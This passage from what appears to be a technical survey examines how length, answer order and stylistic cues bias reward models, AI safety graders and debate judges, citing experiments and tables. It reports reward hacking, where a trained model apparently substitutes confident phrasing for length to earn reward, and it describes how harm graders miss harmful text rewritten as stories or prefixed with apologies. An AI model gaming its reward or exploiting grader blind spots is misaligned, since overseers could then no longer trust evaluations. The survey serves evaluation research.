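If length is penalized, a model could plausibly gain reward by sounding confident instead. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. A length penalty adds to the pressure to drop such phrases because they make answers longer.

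To test for substitution, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting four times. The trained models then answered open-ended trivia questions, rated how likely each answer was to be right, and took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
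|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

With the largest penalty, answers were 17% shorter than without one, but trivia accuracy fell by 15 percentage points and stated confidence rose by four. Training without a penalty had neither effect, so the penalty was responsible. MMLU accuracy held steady, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction had worked.

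There is less evidence for the proposed mechanism. The team didn't measure whether the model came to rely more on confidence to earn reward during training. Confidence rose much less than accuracy fell, so the penalty may have damaged the model's answers in some other way. The 41% has a wide margin of error, from 29% to 52%, and with the smaller penalty the changes in accuracy and confidence could be due to chance. The experiment used only one model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

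It is also a poor guide to how much longer answers would have become without a penalty, because the researchers capped them at 256 tokens during training and the model already started at 192.

### Why a fixed dataset can't settle the question

Most developers test a correction by running the new reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can't always show whether the correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

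Their proof uses a simple reward with three parts: length, a second irrelevant feature and true quality. The second feature could be confidence. The correction removes length from the reward. If the features follow a normal distribution, the effects on the trained model are

change in confidence = −(covariance of length and confidence) / β

change in quality = −(covariance of length and quality) / β.

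Covariance measures how far two features rise and fall together. What matters here is the covariance in the starting model's own answers, not in the test set. Four starting models can therefore have four different outcomes after training with the same corrected reward. With β set to 1, they are:

| Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
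|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but another feature shifts |
| 0.5 | Slightly above 0 | −0.5 | Slightly below 0 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Any change in the irrelevant feature counts as a shift. In this example confidence falls, but if a model's shorter answers were its more confident ones, the covariance would be negative and confidence would rise. The test set is the same in all four cases, so every score computed from it is the same. Adding more answers or measuring more features wouldn't help unless the answers came from the trained models.

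The proof does not apply when the test answers come from the starting model and the developer knows β, because the developer can then reweight the answers with the exponential formula to estimate what training will do. This works badly when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives, because the sample will contain too few of them.

Despite the theorem, ordinary tests are still useful for choosing between reward models. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which reward models' accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.75 with the results of optimising against those models. But a good score on such a test doesn't guarantee that a correction has worked.

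### Re-testing published corrections

The same problem appeared when Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published corrections for length bias. Huang and colleagues' correction fits a smooth curve to the relationship between reward and length, then subtracts that curve from the reward. It cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 over all the answers to general instructions.

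But choosing the best of several answers means comparing answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For three of the five reward models, the correction turned a preference for longer answers into one for shorter answers. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, the corrected version had a lower length-controlled win rate than the original for two models and a higher one for two. One model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

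Removing the length direction worked better. It cut the average within-prompt correlation to 0.04 and improved the win rate for four of the five models, though the fifth model's win rate fell to 46.2%, where 50% would mean no change. Fein and Lamparth led both papers, so the team was testing its own method, and a test by other researchers would be more convincing.

The team also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the re-test. Another 12 reported that the trained models improved, but didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 didn't isolate or measure the correction's effect on the quality of a trained model's answers. None of the 30 had enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed without another replacing it. Many of the corrections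 may still work well.

### What would count as evidence

According to Lamparth and colleagues, a developer should optimise against both the original and the corrected reward, then compare the answers that result. A short training run would do, or simply choosing the highest-scoring of many answers. The comparison needs two kinds of measurement:

- **True quality**, from a source independent of the reward model. Without this, a developer can't tell an improvement from a new way of earning reward.
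- **Other features that the model might exploit.** The researchers recommend at least length, confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

They also advise repeating the test with at least two unrelated starting models, because the theorem shows that the result can depend on the starting model. Developers should also report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction, because halving every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but affects training in the same way as doubling β.

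Even all this evidence would cover only the features the developer chose to measure, but it is still a reasonable standard because comparing two short training runs costs little compared with training a model on a faulty reward. The hardest part is measuring true quality in open-ended conversation, where developers use reward models because they have no better measure.

### How order enters AI-labelled preferences

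A reward model can also learn faults from its training labels. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge picks the better answer in each pair, and its choices are used to train the reward model. Position bias can affect those choices, and what the reward model learns from it depends on how the developer ordered the answers within each pair.

If the order is random, position bias becomes label noise. Suppose one kind of answer is better, and an unbiased judge would choose it 90% of the time. A biased judge does the same on 60% of pairs but picks whichever answer comes first on the other 40%. The better kind comes first in about half of that 40%, so it wins 74% of the labels overall. The reward model still learns which kind is better, but its lead in the Bradley–Terry model shrinks from 2.2 points to about 1. Collecting more labels makes the ranking more certain but doesn't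 restore the lead.

A fixed order is worse because it can create a false signal. Suppose a developer always lists a new model's answer before an old model's. The two models' answers are equally good, but the new model's are longer. On 60 of 100 pairs, the judge would pick the same answer in either order, and each model wins 30 of these. The judge picks whichever answer comes first on another 30 pairs and whichever comes second on the last 10, so the new model wins 60 of the 100 labels. The reward model isn't given the order, and longer answers won more often, so it may learn to reward length even though the judge had no such preference. More labels collected this way would strengthen the mistake.

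As with win rates, the false signal comes from the judge's net bias in one direction. If the judge's verdicts flipped just as often but evenly in both directions, the flips would only add noise.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly models human errors as random noise that averages out to zero, and an AI judge's bias as a fixed function of the input that doesn't cancel with more data. That is too generous to people, who can also share a preference for long answers. But the distinction explains why randomising the order of answers reduces position bias but not length bias. Length is part of the answer, so a judge's preference for it affects the labels in any order. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) warned that labels with this bias could train models to write needlessly long answers.

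Early RLAIF researchers took precautions against position bias. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used Google's PaLM 2 models to label pairs and found the bias especially common in the smaller ones. They had the judge read each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities it gave each answer. If a judge gives an answer an 82% chance of winning when it comes first and 38% when it comes second, the label becomes 60%. The reward model trains on that probability instead of a win or loss, so the label reflects how close the pair was. *HRLAIF* (2024) also included a step to remove position bias from its labels.

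In Lee and colleagues' tests, people preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to those from the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human labels. The difference was small enough to be chance. The experiment didn't test a version without the averaging, so it doesn't show how much that step contributed. The team also found that having the judge score each answer from 1 to 10 during training, which avoids pairs and their order, worked at least as well.

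None of these precautions covers the order of answer options within the user's question. Fein and colleagues gave reward models questions that listed several answers, and moved the correct one from first to last. On maths problems, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy changed by 24 percentage points, though on one of the other three question sets it didn't change at all. Overall, the four newer reward models did better when the correct option came first, while DeBERTa did better when it came last. Fein and colleagues suggest that training could pass such preferences on to new models, but they didn't test this.

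## How do order and length change the results of safety evaluations?

A fixed order can distort a safety comparison just as it distorts training labels. Suppose two models are equally safe, and a developer asks a judge which model gave the safer answer to each of 1,000 risky requests. The developer always lists the new model's answer second, and the judge picks the second answer 60% of the time, so the new model appears to win 60% to 40%. The result would look conclusive because the usual margin of error is about 3 points, and testing more requests would shrink that margin without removing the bias.

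The same mistake can make a less safe model look safer. In the Bradley–Terry model, this judge gives the answer shown second a bonus of about 0.4 points. If an unbiased judge would choose the new model's answer 45% of the time, this one chooses it 55% of the time when it is shown second and 35% when it is shown first. Randomising the order brings the average back to 45%.

The order of answers matters only when a judge compares them. Many safety evaluations instead use a yes-or-no grader, which reads a request and one answer and labels the answer harmful or harmless. The answer's length, wording and format can still affect the label.

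### Order, length and apologies in comparative judging

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges from five model families on safety comparisons. Specialist annotators wrote 576 prompts, and older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 answered them. Trained people labelled which answer was safer in each of 2,303 pairs. Half the pairs concerned child sexual abuse material, and the rest covered other sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm.

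The researchers made one change at a time. They swapped the order of the two answers, reworded an answer to make it longer, put an apology in front of it ("I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this"), added a fake source, or ended it with an offer of further help. The apology left the rest of the answer unchanged, so an unsafe answer was still unsafe.

The researchers ran two tests. The first paired each answer with an altered copy of itself, so the correct verdict was a tie. The score was the share of verdicts for the altered copy minus the share for the original. To test position, they used identical copies and subtracted the share of verdicts for the second from the share for the first. The second test compared answers from two different models, as a real evaluation would. The researchers altered all of one model's answers and measured how many percentage points its win rate moved.

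In the table, a positive number means that the judge favoured the first position, the longer version or the added apology.

| Judge | Position: copies | Position: two models | Length: copies | Length: two models | Apology: copies | Apology: two models | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 9 | 18 | 8 | 0 | 66 | 6 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 48 | 12 | 66% |
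| Command R Plus | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 62% |
| Command R | −36 | 0 | 8 | −1 | −49 | −8 | 62% |
| Mistral Large | 0 | −12 | −5 | −1 | 39 | 1 | 68% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 1 | −1 | −22 | −2 | 40 | 5 | 65% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −1 | −16 | −5 | 0 | 46 | 4 | 70% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −11 | −29 | −12 | −1 | 67 | 10 | 66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5 | −4 | −25 | −1 | 97 | 15 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | −15 | −14 | −1 | 83 | 13 | 68% |
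| GPT-4o mini | 1 | −23 | −9 | −1 | 76 | 12 | 69% |

When judges compared answers from two models, position had the largest effect, changing the win rate by up to 29 points. The judge in the opening example would score −20, because a model wins 40% of the time when its answer comes first and 60% when it comes second. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini were more biased than that. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give the range as 4 to 30 points in their text, but their table includes two judges, Command R and Mistral 8x7B, that position hardly affected.

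Seven of the 11 judges leaned towards the second answer, and the prompt may have encouraged this. In one of its two worked examples, the second output was safer, and the other example was a tie, so neither showed the first output winning.

As in Soumik's tests, most judges recognised identical copies and called a tie. Real answers differ in wording even when they are equally safe, so a tie is harder to spot and order can decide the verdict. GPT-4o, for example, scored 0 on the copies and −15 on the real pairs. But Llama 3 8B and Command R often failed to recognise identical copies and were much steadier on real pairs.

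Apologies showed the reverse pattern. When an apology was the only difference between two copies, GPT-4 Turbo nearly always judged the apologetic one safer. Between two models' answers, the same apology changed the win rate by 15 points, because those answers also differed in substance. Models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so a judge could learn to associate apologies with safety. Fake sources usually lowered a model's win rate, by up to 8 points, and the offer of further help made almost no difference.

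Length changed no judge's win rate by more than 2.5 points. On the copies, most judges slightly preferred the shorter version. This may have been fair, because in the example that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant print, the longer version of a false claim about chemtrails changes "clear" evidence to "irrefutable" evidence, which makes the misinformation more emphatic. The weak effect on real pairs is consistent with judges being asked which answer was safer, since extra detail can make an answer more helpful but is not an obvious reason to call it safer.

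### Why agreement with people didn't predict robustness

Developers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. In this study, that check would have done little to identify the robust judges. Command R and Mistral 8x7B had the smallest position shifts but agreed with people on only 62% and 65% of pairs. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement, 71%, and a position shift of 18 points. Across all 11 judges, those that agreed more with people tended to have somewhat larger position shifts (correlation about 0.5), though with so few judges this could be chance.

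A judge can often agree with people by relying on a shortcut instead of good judgment. Suppose the safer answer is the one with an apology in 80% of pairs. A judge that looked only for apologies would agree with people 80% of the time, more than any judge in the study, but it would choose an unsafe answer if only that answer began with "I'm sorry". To detect the shortcut, a developer has to add or remove the apology while keeping the rest of the answer fixed.

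The agreement figures are also flawed because the judges and the human annotators had different instructions for equally safe answers. The judges' prompt called for a tie, while the researchers encouraged the annotators to choose the better-written answer. A judge that followed its instructions would therefore have disagreed with the annotators on some of these pairs.

### Newer judges

All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), a follow-up by Alloula, Licini and colleagues, including Goldfarb-Tarrant, tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It varied the background information and the safety policy, but not order or length. The judges could use an explanation of unfamiliar slang, but when the policy defined safety differently than they did, they mostly kept to their own definition.

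Tests on other material suggest that position bias persists. In the safety test, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini had the strongest bias, both towards the second answer. In the summary comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o mini and the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 also favoured the second option. This evidence is only indirect, because judging the quality of a summary is a different task from judging safety.

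### Yes-or-no graders and style

Ordinary changes of style can make a harm grader miss harmful answers. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. A human annotator who hadn't seen the original labels gave almost exactly the same labels to the rewritten answers. Four graders trained to detect harm then labelled all the versions.

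| Grader | Missed, original (of 50) | Missed, bullet points | Missed, news | Missed, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench grader | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The HarmBench grader missed three times as many harmful answers when they read like stories. It also raised fewer false alarms, 7 instead of 11. As a result, it labelled 39% of the stories harmful compared with 55% of the originals, although the true figure was 50% for both. If the same error rates held elsewhere, a model that wrote plainly and was harmful about 26% of the time would get the same 39% score as a model that wrote in the style of stories and was harmful 50% of the time.

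The sample is small. WildGuard's increase, for example, comes from five answers. The effect also depended on the grader. Llama Guard 3 missed no more harm in stories than in the originals, though it raised a few more false alarms.

The closest evidence for newer graders comes from *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026). *Style Over Substance* added fixed sentences before or after each of 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, leaving the replies themselves unchanged. It also measured how often each grader changed its label when given the same text twice.

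Some of the added text, such as a disclaimer or a closing lecture about responsibility, affected only the tone. These additions reversed 2.1% of the correct labels from GPT-4o mini and 1.7% of those from Llama Guard 4, a filter that Meta built for deployed systems. Both figures are several times the graders' ordinary variation. The other language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, had 0.6% or less of their correct labels reversed. Among these additions, a passage of ethical reflection had the largest effect, reversing 4.8% of GPT-4o mini's labels on harmful replies, but there was only weak evidence that it pushed the grader towards "safe" rather than in both directions.

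Adding a disclaimer sometimes made a grader stricter. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 10 harmful replies that it had missed without the disclaimer, and missed none that it had caught before. Additions that also contained a claim, such as an opening refusal, changed many more of the labels from GPT-4o mini and Llama Guard 4, but few of those from the other language models.

These effects are small for most graders compared with Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's apology results, possibly because the tasks differ. A yes-or-no grader has to decide whether harmful content is present, and a polite sentence doesn't remove it. A comparative judge that sees harmful content in both answers still has to choose between them or call a tie, and may use the politeness to decide. This explanation is untested, because the two studies used mostly different models and prompts.

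None of these experiments isolates length. The rewritten answers also changed in tone and layout, and Zhou and colleagues didn't vary the length of the sentences they added. It therefore remains uncertain how much a harm grader's label depends on length alone.

### Order inside the safety policy

A yes-or-no grader sees only one answer, but its instructions still have an order. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave four small models a written policy and records of what AI agents had done, and asked whether each agent had behaved safely. They then reworded and rearranged the policy, and three annotators checked that its meaning hadn't changed.

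These rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the changes that occurred when a model saw the same prompt again. For three of the four models, moving the policy's exceptions into a section at the front had the largest effect. Xu and colleagues similarly found that the order of scores and criteria in a rubric affected the result. Depending on the model, 18% to 43% of the changed verdicts were on cases that people had found clear. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed no more verdicts after a rewrite than when it saw the same prompt again.

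### What laboratories document

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) describes a detailed correction for order. A model graded pairs of ChatGPT answers to the same request from users with different names, and decided whether, for example, giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. If the woman's answer had always come first, a grader that favoured one option could have reported a gender bias that didn't exist.

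The researchers found that the grader strongly preferred one option or the other, even after they swapped the order, and that the direction of the preference depended on the wording of the question. They therefore ran every comparison in both orders and kept the lower of the two probabilities for each conclusion. If the grader gave a conclusion 70% in one order and 20% in the other, they counted it as 20%, rather than the average of 45%, and then rescaled the options to add up to 100%. They report that other ways of combining the orders produced similar overall results. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 still includes a First-Person Fairness Evaluation.

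System cards also report scores for answers graded one at a time, so there is no order of candidates to affect the result. Other grading errors can still affect these scores. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI traced a low score on hateful content to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows.

Anthropic uses a pairwise grader to test political bias. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), each tested model answers 1,350 pairs of requests that take opposite sides of an issue, such as arguing for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades the two answers. The grader chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful", according to *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the public description of the code. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives the third option a probability above 50%.

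Anthropic doesn't mention swapping or randomising the order of the two answers, either in the post or in that description. Because the score uses only the third option, "similarly helpful", a judge's preference for one position couldn't make the tested model appear to favour one party, but it could still affect the total. If "similarly helpful" gets 55% in one order and 45% in the other, the pair counts as even-handed only in the first.

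Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against two other models. The grader agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time on whether a pair was even-handed, compared with 85% agreement among people in a similar test. Agreement between the models shows that the results don't depend heavily on one of them, but graders that share a position bias could agree and still be wrong. High agreement was also easier to reach by chance because most pairs were even-handed.

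Correcting for length in this evaluation would remove part of what it should detect, because Anthropic counts it as bias when a model writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Graders disagree about how much such differences matter. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs that Claude rejected, even though the responses clearly differed in depth and evidence. The choice between these two graders affected Llama 4's score the most.

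Some general tools check for order effects. For example, the pairwise grader in Microsoft's *Grader* documentation runs each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. But developers have no common standard to follow. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no single broad safety protocol that covered the leading models consistently. Organisations use different judges and report their methods differently, which makes their safety scores hard to compare.

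### When a bias changes the ranking

A judge's errors mostly cancel out in win rates if they are unrelated to which model wrote the answer. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated their tests without any changes, GPT-4 Turbo reversed 5.7% of its verdicts, but no judge's win rates changed by more than 0.6 points. Randomising the order of the answers turns position bias into this kind of error, as it does with training labels.

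The added noise makes differences in safety harder to detect. Suppose one model's answer is safer in 60% of pairs, but order alone decides 40% of the verdicts. With random ordering, the safer model still wins, but by 56 to 44 instead of 60 to 40. Because the lead is smaller, the developer needs nearly three times as many pairs to detect it with the same confidence. With the original number of pairs, a close comparison may end with the wrong model ahead by chance.

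If a judge always sees two models' answers in the same order, position bias reverses their ranking whenever it favours the weaker model by more than the true difference between them. A judge's preference for a certain style can also reverse the ranking, even when the order is randomised. For example, a judge that rewards apologies will favour the model that apologises more often, whether its answer appears first or second.

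A large error can leave a ranking unchanged if it affects all the models in the same direction. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded six models' answers to 400 harmful requests, using 12 versions of the grading prompt with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, yet it was the least safe model under every version. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had closer harm rates, and their order depended on the version. GLM-5's rate was 7.9% and Claude's was 5.8% under one version, compared with 15.0% and 16.8% under another.

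Zhang's data support a stable ranking only for last place, though Zhang describes both ends as stable. When Zhang resampled the requests, the order of the two safest models, MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1, depended on the prompt in about half the samples. Most of the variation in harm rates came from requests for copyrighted text, where people may reasonably disagree about what is harmful. Across the 12 prompts, the harm rate for those requests varied by 39.6 points, while the rate for every other category varied by at most 5.4 points.

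Sometimes the models' scores are too close for a ranking to mean much. In the test set that Zhou and colleagues used, the language-model graders labelled between 93% and 100% of each model's supposedly harmful replies unsafe, and different graders rated different models safest. When the researchers resampled the replies, six of the seven language-model graders rated the same model safest in only 39% to 85% of the samples. The added sentences also changed the ranking, but no more than the choice of replies could have.

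A developer can judge how reliable a ranking is by comparing the gaps between models with the change in scores from swapping the order of responses or altering their style. In Anthropic's political test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 94% and 97%. An order effect of a few points could rearrange those four, and Anthropic sensibly treats them as similar. Llama 4, at 66%, is too far behind for such a small effect to change its rank, though its score would still depend on how heavily the grader weighs differences in depth.

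## Do speaking order and length sway the judges of AI debates?

Debate is meant for questions that the judge, whether a person or a weaker model, can't settle alone. Two models argue for different answers, and each points out mistakes in the other's case. Supporters assume that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, so the model with the true answer should win more often. If they're right, developers could train models to give true answers, even on questions the developers can't check, by rewarding them for winning debates.

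In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran a test that later studies have often copied. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw the question, the two answers and the debate, but not the story. The debaters could quote from the story, and a tool showed the judge which quotations were genuine. After three rounds, AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%. Without a debate, the figures were 48% and 60%.

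A debate judge compares two answers, as in any pairwise judging, but each answer has an advocate. A skilled advocate can make a wrong answer look almost as good as the right one. Order affects AI judges most when the answers seem close in quality, so we might expect debates to increase position bias.

### Answer order, speaking order and the last word

Suppose the question is whether a stranger in a story is a spy or a doctor. Alice argues for "spy" and Bob for "doctor". The judge's prompt lists one answer first, usually as A, and shows one side's speeches before the other's. One debater may also give a final speech that the opponent can't answer.

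The order of the answers, the order of the speeches and who speaks last are usually linked. If Alice defends answer A and opens every round, Bob's answer comes second in the list, his speeches follow hers in the transcript, and he closes the debate. A judge that picks Bob too often may prefer the label B, prefer the later text, or be persuaded by Bob's closing points because nobody has answered them. The last of these isn't really a bias in the judge, because Bob has had an extra chance to attack Alice's case, which could mislead an unbiased judge too.

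The format of the debate determines how large this advantage can be. In a sequential debate, Bob reads Alice's speech before writing his own for the same round. In a simultaneous debate, both write at once and have seen only the earlier rounds. The transcript still shows one speech before the other, but neither debater can respond to the other's final speech. Another option is to give Alice a closing rebuttal, so that she speaks both first and last.

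### Exchanging the speeches or holding a new debate

A researcher can reverse the order of a debate in several ways, which test different things.

| Change | What stays the same | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| List the two answers in the other order | Every speech and its place in the transcript | The effect of answer order on the judge |
| Exchange the two speeches in every round | The wording of every speech | The effect of reading order on the judge |
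| Hold a new debate with the other side opening | The question and the two answers | The effect of speaking order on the debaters and the judge together |

The second method works only for simultaneous debates. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that the second speaker in a sequential debate responds to what the first has said. If a researcher swapped the speeches, the judge would read Bob's reply before the argument it answers, and the debate would no longer make sense.

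A new debate avoids this problem, but Alice may think of a better argument the second time, so a different verdict on one question doesn't show that order mattered. Over many questions, such differences average out, leaving the overall advantage of speaking first or last. This advantage includes any change in how debaters argue when they speak last, so measuring it helps a developer who wants to know whether a format is fair. To learn whether a judge treats the same words differently in a different position, the developer has to keep the speeches and swap their order.

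Khan and colleagues showed each debate to the AI judges twice, with the same speeches but the debaters' order reversed the second time. Because the answers A and B also changed places, the test can't separate a preference for the first-listed answer from a preference for the first speaker. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a 2024 study from Google DeepMind, instead generated new debates for the reverse order, so its results combine the judge's bias with any change in how the debaters argued.

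### Which side AI judges favour

Some early AI judges favoured whoever spoke late. In 2024, researchers found that GPT-3.5 tended to choose the side that spoke last, and GPT-4 favoured late speakers in the Debatrix study that year.

Khan and colleagues found position bias in all their AI judges, and the most in GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo was less confident on average in debates where swapping the order changed its verdict. But it was sometimes more than 98% confident in one answer and then chose the other after the swap. They put such cases at 25%, apparently meaning a quarter of the reversals, though they had expected the judge to reverse only when it gave each answer a probability near 50%. A developer who keeps only an AI judge's confident verdicts would therefore still keep some that depend on order.

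The evidence on the human judges is less clear. One passage calls their position bias minimal compared with the AI judges' bias, while another describes it as similar to GPT-4-Turbo's. The comparison used only 47 questions.

The DeepMind study covered four AI judges and nine sets of questions, including mathematics, coding and logic. It measured the average position of the answer each judge chose, where 1.5 would mean no overall lean. Judges often leaned towards one position, more so in debates than when they answered directly or questioned a single adviser. Like other net measures, this one misses changes of verdict that cancel out.

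The same study found that judging both orders didn't change average accuracy. This doesn't rule out position bias, because the researchers had already randomised whether the correct answer came first, so a preference for one position helped the correct side about as often as it hurt it. In Khan and colleagues' set-up, by contrast, the original order always put the correct answer first, according to a private communication that the DeepMind researchers cite. A judge that preferred the first answer would have looked more accurate than it was, so reversing the order was essential.

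The study's test of whether speaking last helps has a similar problem, because average accuracy can hide the advantage. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between simultaneous debates and sequential ones, in which the second speaker closes, and concluded that any advantage from speaking last was unimportant. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when the correct side speaks last and 60% of the time when it speaks first. If each happens in half the debates, the judge's average accuracy is 70%, which is what it might be if speaking last had no effect. To detect the advantage, a researcher has to compare how often the first and second speakers win.

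In a 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, debated 145 questions about moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In sequential debates, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest and weakest debaters. If o3 won nearly every debate whether it spoke first or second, and each model spoke second half the time, the second speaker's win rate would stay near 50% regardless of the judge's bias.

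Some of the second speaker's advantage might instead come from having the easier side to defend. In each sequential debate, one model chose its side after reading a description of a judge who held opposing views. Models often changed sides to please this imagined judge, but the real judge was told to stay objective. If the model that chose its side also spoke first, the second speaker would more often have defended the position that the models originally held. That would have helped the second speaker, because models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed.

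The researchers also could not tell whether the judge's preference made its verdicts less accurate, because the questions had no agreed answers. The judge chose the same side of a question in about 86% of its repeated trials, even though the debaters changed, so its own bias on the question evidently had a large effect on its verdicts.

### Longer speeches and Khan's controls

Khan and colleagues first suspected a length bias when they tried to improve their debaters. In one method, a model criticised a draft argument and then revised it. The revised arguments won more debates, but they were also longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments were any better.

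Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo were told to write speeches of 100, 200 or 300 words in a tournament over 291 questions. When GPT-4-Turbo judged, debaters with longer speeches earned higher ratings. The test doesn't separate length from content, because a 300-word speech has room for more quotations and more replies to the opponent. But it does show that a debater could win more often by writing more, whether or not its answer was correct.

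Their main experiments therefore controlled both order and length:

- Both debaters wrote at the same time and had nearly identical instructions.
- The AI judge assessed every debate in both orders.
- The researchers asked for about 100 words per speech and rejected speeches outside a range of 70 to 150 words.
- Debate transcripts and consultancy transcripts had the same limit of 900 words. A consultant, arguing alone, could use 300 words per speech.

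AI judges were right 76% of the time after debates and 54% of the time after consultancies. Without the limit imposed by the last control, debate might have scored higher simply because two models supplied more information than one.

Word limits also control the average length of speeches better than they control the length of each one. One debater may still write 70 words and the other 150, and the longer speech could have an advantage. Tighter limits would reduce this difference but leave debaters less room to explain, which some judges might find unhelpful. In a survey of 16 of the human judges, 56% said longer arguments were easier to judge, and 38% said length made no difference.

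### When people judged detective stories

The most recent test of speaking order used human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models write 68 debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate but not the story, and decided which side was right.

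In every debate, the two sides first described the events, then made their accusations, then rebutted each other. Side A spoke first in each stage. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the four debates without added rhetorical tricks, the difference was larger, at 75% and 32%.

Speaking order never changed within a story, so this apparent strong preference for the first speaker may reflect differences between the stories. The debater who accused the culprit spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two. The table gives the results for each story. The human figures cover only the people who explained their verdicts. The last column shows how many of the six AI screening judges were right about the debate without added tricks.

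| Story | Culprit's accuser spoke | People who were right | AI judges who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 72% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 51% | 5 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 29% | 3 of 6 |

The two stories in which the correct side spoke first may simply have been easier for people. Even if speaking order had no effect, randomly dividing four stories into two pairs would put the two easiest together one time in three. Having 369 participants doesn't solve this, because more people reading the same four stories can't show how other stories would turn out. Liu and colleagues argue that their design avoids confounding because each order occurred in two stories, but this balances only the number of stories, not their difficulty.

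Some evidence suggests that the clues in the stories mattered. In *The Diamond Necklace*, 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. Many of those 16 suspected a colonel because his large pockets could have hidden the necklace, and overlooked the thief's heel marks.

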